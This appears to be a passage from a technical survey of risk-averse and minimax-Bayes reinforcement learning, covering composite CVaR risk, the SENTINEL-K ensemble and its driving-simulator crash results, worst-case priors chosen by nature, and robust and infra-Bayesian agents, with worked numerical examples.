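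Earlier methods added a measure of epistemic risk to a measure of aleatory risk. Eriksson and colleagues argue that, with coherent measures and their own definition of the aleatory term, this sum equals composite risk with a plain average as the outer measure. In the noisy version of the running example, the risky action succeeds with probability 0.9 in G and 0.1 in B. For a single try with α = 0.25, the CVaR is 0.6 in G, where 10 of the worst 25 cases in every 100 are failures, and 0 in B. At p = 0.5, the plain average is 0.3, because the good model offsets the bad one. Composite risk with α = 0.25 in both layers gives 0, which is also the CVaR of the overall distribution of rewards. In a test with random mixtures of 100 normal distributions, the additive score also understated the risk, most of all for α below 0.5, and the composite score came closer to the true CVaR. The argument applies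 only to this particular sum, and a designer could make a method as pessimistic as desired by giving the epistemic term a larger weight.

Composite risk also differs from the CVaR of the total return, and can be less cautious. Suppose one environment always returns 0, while an equally likely one returns 10 but has a 5% chance of −100. With α = 0.5, composite risk is −1 and the CVaR of the total return is −5. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) optimise the CVaR of the total return while planning over beliefs. They show that this CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary who can make bad environments and bad luck more likely, as long as no complete history becomes more than 1/α times as probable. Their approach therefore uses a single α for both kinds of risk, whereas composite risk lets a designer set a separate level for each.

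Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, also nest two coherent measures, but they apply both at every step instead of once to the whole return, which allows ordinary backward planning. They justify the nesting with the example of a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution. A nested measure can require a good result for that group even in the worst half of the plausible distributions, a meaning that is lost when all the distributions are pooled into one.

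### SENTINEL-K

SENTINEL-K estimates composite risk without an explicit model of the environment. It trains K neural networks, each of which predicts a distribution of returns for every action by assigning probabilities to 51 fixed values. The spread within one network's prediction represents aleatory uncertainty. To represent epistemic uncertainty, the algorithm bootstraps the data, giving each network each observation with probability one third. The networks therefore learn from different data, and their predictions differ where data are scarce. To choose an action, the algorithm computes the CVaR of each network's distribution, applies the outer CVaR across the networks and takes the action with the highest result. With four equally weighted networks and α = 0.25, the outer CVaR is the lowest of the four networks' CVaRs.

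In practice, SENTINEL-K weights the networks unequally. It uses follow-the-regularised-leader, a method from online learning that favours the options with the best record without putting all the weight on one. Since the true return distribution is unknown, the algorithm compares each network with the average of all of them. Eriksson and colleagues say they aim to give less weight to networks that are far too optimistic or pessimistic, but their printed formula gives these networks more weight. In their worked example, the network furthest from the average gets the largest weight (0.40 out of 1), so it is unclear which version of the weighting produced the results.

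The main experiment used a simulated five-lane highway with ten other cars. An episode ended after a crash or 40 time steps. The table shows averages over 20 runs, with standard errors for the crash counts.

| Method | Return | CVaR of return (α = 0.25) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL-4, composite risk | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 ± 44 |
| SENTINEL-4, risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 ± 100 |
| SENTINEL-4, additive risk | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 ± 128 |
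| CDQN (a single network of the same type) | 26.0 | 19.5 | 840 ± 150 |
| VDQN with CVaR | 24.4 | 16.6 | 871 ± 171 |
| UA-DQN (adds the two variances) | 24.5 | 16.9 | 1,061 ± 14 |
| VDQN, risk-neutral | 23.3 | 14.3 | 1,252 ± 170 |

The three versions of SENTINEL-4 serve as an ablation, a test that changes one component at a time. Replacing one network with a risk-neutral ensemble of four reduced the number of crashes by 222, and using composite risk reduced it by another 276. Additive risk made no clear difference. The ensemble took about 3.4 times as much computing time as the single network.

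### How much fewer crashes prove

These counts show that composite risk worked better than the alternatives in this simulator, but they are weaker evidence of safety. The reward already penalised unsafe driving, and the composite agent also earned the highest average return, so some of its advantage may come from learning the task better rather than from caution. The absolute crash rate is also uncertain, because the text and the list of settings give 100,000 steps per run, while the caption of the crash plot gives a million. If the counts cover whole runs, 341 crashes would mean that roughly 13% of episodes ended in a crash with 100,000 steps, or 1.3% with a million. Neither rate would be acceptable on a road, although both include crashes from the early, partly random phase of training.

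A more basic doubt is whether the learned distributions describe real risks. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested this on simplified Atari games by restarting the simulator 2,000 times from the same situation for each of the two best actions. Depending on the game and the algorithm, 40–95% of the strongest risk differences that the networks predicted were false. In all three games, for the type of network used in SENTINEL-K, choosing the action with the better predicted CVaR picked the safer action less often than ignoring risk did. Averaging five networks of a related type reduced the errors but did not make the predictions reliable. In a test environment with known risks, the same audit confirmed 96–100% of the real differences, so the method can detect risk where it exists. Prasad did not test SENTINEL-K, whose pessimistic use of disagreement differs from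 averaging, but SENTINEL-K's crash counts cannot show whether its learned distributions describe real risks either.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, similarly use an ensemble of return distributions and CVaR, for simulated intersections without traffic lights. They point out that the learned policy has no formal safety guarantee, and add a filter that corrects dangerous actions and becomes stricter when the networks disagree. Even so, when they tested one version on left turns in denser traffic, the share of episodes ending in a collision or another violation rose from 4.5% to 7.9%. A violation rate measured under one set of conditions may therefore be a poor guide to the rate under another.

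### Cautious first, curious later

Epistemic uncertainty gives an agent reason both to avoid an action and to try it. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) treats regions of high epistemic uncertainty as promising to explore during training, whereas a risk-averse agent would avoid them. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis suggested in 2019 that an agent could change λ over time.

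Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) develop a similar idea with quantiles in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*. At each planning step, their agent values an action's future at a chosen quantile of its posterior distribution. A low quantile makes the agent cautious, the median makes it roughly risk-neutral, and a high quantile makes it optimistic. The quantile's effect shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

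In a ten-state version of River Swim, the agent has to travel far to find the large reward. Agents with fixed quantiles of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed near the start, and their regret grew roughly in proportion to time. Caution does not fully explain this, because 0.5 is close to neutral. These agents also plan as if their belief will never change, so they place no value on information. In a grid with a shortcut that usually led into a trap, some caution helped. The 0.3 quantile generally had lower regret than 0.5, but 0.1 was sometimes worse than 0.3.

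The adaptive version starts with low quantiles and raises them over time, especially for actions the agent has rarely tried. Song and colleagues prove that, in finite environments, its Bayesian regret grows no faster than the square root of time, up to logarithmic factors. The adaptive version had lower regret than posterior sampling in both environments. They also distinguish the risk of acting on poor estimates from the risk of actions that are dangerous in themselves.

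Delaying exploration helps only if the agent learns something useful in the meantime. In the trap grid, it can gather data on ordinary moves before deciding whether to take the shortcut. In the running example, the agent learns nothing from the safe action, so if it becomes bolder with time, it would eventually try the risky action with the same belief of 0.5 and the same possible loss as at the start. If the environment is G, the agent would also have given up 0.8 in every episode it waited.

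## Choosing the prior as if nature were an opponent

A risk-averse agent still depends on its prior, and it may have no evidence that favours one prior over another. A common choice in such cases is a uniform prior, which gives every candidate environment the same weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead look for the prior that would hurt the agent most, and for a policy that does well even then. (The five authors, Thomas Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis, Hannes Eriksson, Divya Grover and Emilio Jorge, contributed equally.)

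Statisticians have long studied this idea, called minimax-Bayes, for simple estimation problems, but reinforcement learning researchers had paid it little attention. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis had made a start in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (2014), where they treated the search for a worst-case prior as a zero-sum game and adapted results from bandit theory to solve a restricted version of it.

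### The game against nature

The agent picks a policy π, and an imagined opponent called nature picks a prior β over the environments. Neither sees the other's choice. The agent tries to minimise the Bayesian regret, and nature tries to maximise it. In the two-step example, nature chooses p. Playing safe has a Bayesian regret of 0.8p, which is small when p is low, and exploring has a Bayesian regret of 0.6(1 − p), which is small when p is high. The lowest Bayesian regret the agent can achieve is the smaller of the two, which is largest where they are equal, at p = 3/7. The worst-case prior is therefore the belief at which the agent is indifferent between exploring and playing safe, with a Bayesian regret of 0.343.

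The agent can limit its regret to this amount without knowing nature's choice, but it has to randomise. If it explores with probability q, its expected regret is 0.8(1 − q) in G and 0.6q in B. These are equal at q = 4/7.

| Policy | Regret in G | Regret in B | Average return in G | Average return in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe twice | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Explore | 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Explore with probability 4/7 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 1.657 | 0.857 |

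The best response to a uniform prior is to explore, which risks a regret of 0.6. If the uniform prior is right, exploring has a Bayesian regret of 0.3. The randomised policy's regret is then 0.043 higher on average, but its worst case is 0.343 instead of 0.6. That worst case is an average over the agent's coin toss, so in a single episode in G the agent still loses 0.8 if the toss results in playing safe.

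The worst-case prior also depends on the horizon. With ten steps, playing safe in G loses 4 while exploring in B still loses 0.6, so the worst-case prior falls to p = 0.13 and the minimax policy explores 87% of the time. A uniform prior therefore can't simply replace the worst-case prior.

### Regret or worst-case return

Nature could instead try to minimise the agent's return rather than maximise its regret. In the example, it would then put all its weight on B, and the agent's best reply would be to play safe. Playing safe guarantees a return of 1.2, but has a regret of 0.8 if the environment is G.

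Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret because worst-case return can lead to absurd solutions. If one candidate environment gives no reward for anything, nature can choose it, and every policy, good or bad, then has the same worst-case return of zero. Such an environment doesn't affect worst-case regret, because even an oracle would get no reward there.

Regret isn't the right measure for every purpose. The minimax-regret agent gets a return of only 0.6 in B four times out of seven, so an agent that must never fall below 1.2 should always play safe instead. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) recommends worst-case return when a result below some threshold is unacceptable, and gives the example of minimising casualties in surgery. Regret is also harder to compute, because the algorithm needs the best achievable return in every candidate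 environment.

### When the game has a solution

A zero-sum game has a value if the lowest regret the agent can guarantee equals the highest regret nature can force. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the game has a value, for both return and Bayesian regret, when the sets of environments, states and actions are finite, the horizon is finite and the agent knows the reward function. Under these conditions there are finitely many deterministic adaptive policies, and every randomised policy is equivalent to a lottery over them. Expected regret is then linear in the lottery's probabilities and in the prior's weights, so the standard minimax theorem applies.

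The guarantee holds for each environment as well as for every prior. For a fixed policy, Bayesian regret is an average of the regrets in the different environments, so it can't exceed the largest of them. An opponent that knew the policy would pick the worst environment. The policy with the lowest worst-case Bayesian regret over priors therefore also has the lowest worst-case regret over environments.

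After finding the worst-case prior, the agent still has to mix exploring and playing safe in the right proportion. At that prior, p = 3/7, both policies are Bayes-optimal, with a Bayesian regret of 0.343, but an agent that follows only one of them risks a regret of 0.6 or 0.8.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that the game generally has no value if the agent may use only deterministic policies. It has none in the two-step example, where the best deterministic policies have a worst-case regret of 0.6 but nature can force only 0.343. Except in trivial cases, the game also has no value if regret compares the agent with the Bayes-optimal policy for nature's prior instead of an oracle that knows the environment. This is because the agent could always bring this regret to zero if it saw the prior, but not if it had to commit to a policy first.

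They left open whether the game has a value for infinite families of priors. An important case is the family of Dirichlet-product priors, which give each state-action pair its own independent distribution over transition probabilities. One obstacle is that a mixture of two such priors is generally not in the family, so nature cannot mix its choices as the standard theorem requires. *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality* (2024) has the same objective, a possibly randomised policy that minimises worst-case regret over a class of environments, and uses duality to bound that regret.

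### Computing the prior and the policy

Gradient descent-ascent adjusts the policy and the prior together. In each round, the algorithm samples environments from the current prior, changes the policy slightly to reduce regret, and moves the prior towards environments where regret is high. Suppose p = 0.5 in the two-step example and the agent explores half the time. Its regret is 0.4 in G and 0.3 in B, so the prior moves towards G, which makes exploring more attractive. Once the agent explores more than 4/7 of the time, its regret is higher in B and the prior moves back towards B. The policy and prior may circle the solution without converging, and the algorithm returns a pair chosen at random from the whole run.

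Kleine Buening and colleagues show convergence only when the set of environments is finite and the policy's action probabilities can be adjusted separately after each history. Even then, they guarantee only a nearly stationary point, where small changes to the policy barely reduce its worst-case regret but larger changes might reduce it more. The bound on the number of rounds grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the horizon, so it offers little practical reassurance.

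For finite sets, a cutting-plane method can also narrow down the worst-case prior. It needs a planner that can find the Bayes-optimal policy for any belief. The algorithm picks a belief near the centre of the remaining candidates and computes the best policy for it. That policy's regret is linear in the belief, so it falls in one direction. The algorithm discards the beliefs on that side, since the same policy would have lower regret there and the worst-case prior therefore cannot be among them.

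In the two-step example, the algorithm starts at p = 0.5, where exploring is best. The regret of exploring falls as p rises, so the algorithm discards everything above 0.5. At p = 0.25, playing safe is best and its regret falls as p decreases, so the algorithm discards everything below 0.25. Two more cuts leave the range from 0.375 to 0.4375, which contains 3/7.

With more environments, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. For 16 environments, the beliefs have 15 dimensions, and about 26 cuts shrink the volume as much as halving every side of a 15-dimensional box. The planner can also be approximate. If its policies are always within ε of the optimum, the resulting prior forces a regret within ε of the true worst case. The planner takes most of the computation because it has to search the belief tree.

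### What the experiments found

The simplest experiments used bandits with discounted rewards, in which each action either succeeds or fails. Each action had an independent Beta prior over its success rate. The Gittins index, a classical method, gives the Bayes-optimal policy for these problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues fixed one action's prior and varied the other's. Regret was highest when the two priors were the same, so that the agent had no initial reason to prefer either action.

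With two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each action. This is close to the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), but puts slightly more weight on success rates near 0 and 1. With more actions or a higher discount factor, the worst prior put more weight on middling success rates. The search covered only independent Beta priors, so a prior that links the actions could be worse.

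The next experiments used finite sets of random MDPs. With two MDPs and five steps, the minimax policy had the same regret in both environments, as in the running example. On five sets of 16 MDPs, its worst-case regret was significantly lower than that of the best response to a uniform prior. This is more a check on the algorithm than independent evidence for the approach, since the minimax policy is designed to minimise worst-case regret.

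The hardest test used an infinite set of MDPs with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps. In this setting, the game may not have a value, gradient descent-ascent has no convergence guarantee, and the solutions are only approximate. The experiment compared the minimax policy with the best responses to the uniform prior and to the approximate worst-case prior on six test distributions, which included deterministic environments and the Chain task. The minimax policy was the most robust across the six. Because the distributions were hand-picked, the tests can reveal weaknesses but can't establish the policy's worst case.

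### Partners as environments

An agent that works with strangers faces a similar problem, known as ad hoc teamwork. If the partners follow fixed policies, the agent can treat their behaviour as part of the environment. Villin and colleagues therefore let nature choose a distribution over teams, including teams made entirely of copies of the agent. With finitely many possible partners, the game again has a value.

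They trained some agents to maximise worst-case return ("maximin return") and others to minimise worst-case regret. To keep worst-case return meaningful, they assume that the agent's choice of policy makes some difference with every team. This rules out the environment with no rewards, but the agent can still be too cautious. In the running example, B satisfies the condition and the maximin agent still never explores.

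One test was a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 points if they both cooperate and 1 point if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The other test was a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. The table shows the results, with standard errors over three training runs for the cooking scores with unseen partners.

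| Training method | Dilemma: worst return | Dilemma: worst regret | Cooking: average, training partners | Cooking: average, unseen partners | Cooking: worst, unseen partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 3.00 | 9.00 | 266.9 | 195.7 ± 6.2 | 66.0 ± 6.8 |
| Minimax regret | 2.26 | 3.79 | 232.0 | 172.2 ± 15.4 | 65.1 ± 16.0 |
| Uniform over teams | 2.00 | 4.97 | 209.7 | 151.4 ± 19.5 | 33.6 ± 5.9 |
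| Past versions of itself | 0.14 | 10.56 | 129.9 | 152.2 ± 16.8 | 16.7 ± 11.7 |
| Copies of itself | 0.47 | 10.19 | 124.8 | 117.4 ± 12.5 | 6.7 ± 3.5 |
| None (random actions) | 1.50 | 5.50 | 42.8 | 32.2 | 0.0 |

In the dilemma, the maximin agent's worst partner is one that always defects, so nature keeps choosing it and the agent learns to defect. Two copies of this agent earn 3 points each when they could have earned 12, a regret of 9. Even acting at random has a lower worst-case regret. Villin and colleagues note that the agent never learns how to play with a cooperative partner because it hardly meets one in training. They suggest that another policy could have the same worst-case return and do better with other partners.

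In the cooking game, agents trained with maximin did clearly better with unseen partners than agents trained uniformly, both on average and in the worst case. Robustness may not be the whole reason, because the uniform agent had not learned its own task well. Uniform training is meant to maximize the average score with the training partners, yet it scored 209.7 on that measure, against 266.9 for maximin training. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix of partners worked like a curriculum and sped up learning. They suspect that minimax regret scored lower because of poor estimates of the best achievable return with each partner.

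The maximin agent's worst score was 225.3 with training partners, 66.0 with unseen ones, and 224.9 with a third set from the Melting Pot benchmark. Its worst score therefore depends heavily on how well the training partners represent the new ones.

Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for unseen partners who resemble the training partners. If each new team is within distance ε of a training team, the worst-case return falls by less than εT²r/2, where T is the number of rounds and r the largest payoff. For the dilemma, they set ε = 0.5, so a partner's probability of cooperating can differ from a training partner's by up to 0.25. With three rounds and a top payoff of 5, the bound on the loss is 11.25. The worst-case return with training partners was only 3, and no return can be negative, so the guarantee adds no information here. It ensures a positive return only for ε below about 0.13.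 The corresponding bound on the increase in regret is 22.5, although no regret in this game can exceed 15.

The maximin agent still earned at least 3 with the 512 unseen partners, but the payoffs explain this without the theorem. A player who defects until its partner first cooperates gets at least 1 point per round until then and 5 in the round when the partner cooperates, so it earns at least 3 against anyone.

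### Other ways to plan for the worst

Robust MDPs also protect an agent against a bad environment, but they usually start from a model that the designer considers roughly right. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), the agent maximises its return under the worst transition probabilities within a Kullback–Leibler divergence δ of a nominal model. The adversary can choose these probabilities separately for each state and action. If a risky action succeeds 90% of the time in the nominal model, the adversary can reduce this to 60% when δ is 0.31 and to zero when δ is 2.3. Wang and colleagues show that for very small δ, learning a robust policy takes about as many samples as learning an ordinary one.

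Bayesian versions of this approach prepare for the worst environment that is plausible under a posterior. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that this still takes a particular prior as given, whereas in their game nature chooses the prior. The usual objective is also worst-case return, so a robust agent that considers both G and B plausible would always play safe.

Infra-Bayesian agents assign no probabilities to some of their hypotheses. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built one that averages over hypotheses where it has a reasonable prior and assumes the worst where it has none. In one test, the success rate of the first action could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and that of the second from 0.4 to 0.8, and both could change at every step. The agent always chose the second action,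 which guarantees an average reward of 0.4, but its regret can reach 0.3 per step. A minimax-regret agent would choose the first action three times in eight, and its expected regret would be at most 0.19 per step.

Another test shows both the benefit and the drawback of assuming the worst. One of two actions gives a higher reward, but in risky worlds it also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of only 1% had a median regret of 609.6 and suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6 and suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs, the same as a Bayesian agent with the right prior. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided every catastrophe, but its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the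 right prior.

### What the guarantee covers

The minimax-Bayes theorems assume that the agent knows the reward function and is uncertain only about transitions. The running example fits this if success and failure are states with known rewards of 1 and 0. If those rewards do not reflect what the designer wants, the agent can have low worst-case regret and still behave unacceptably.

The guarantee also holds only for the environments in the model. Suppose a third environment, D, gives −5 for each risky action. An agent that considers only G and B explores with probability 4/7, and its expected regret in D is 3.2, more than nine times the guaranteed 0.343. If the designer adds D to the candidates, the worst-case prior puts weight 7/8 on G and 1/8 on D. The minimax policy then explores with probability only 1/8, and its worst-case regret is 0.7.
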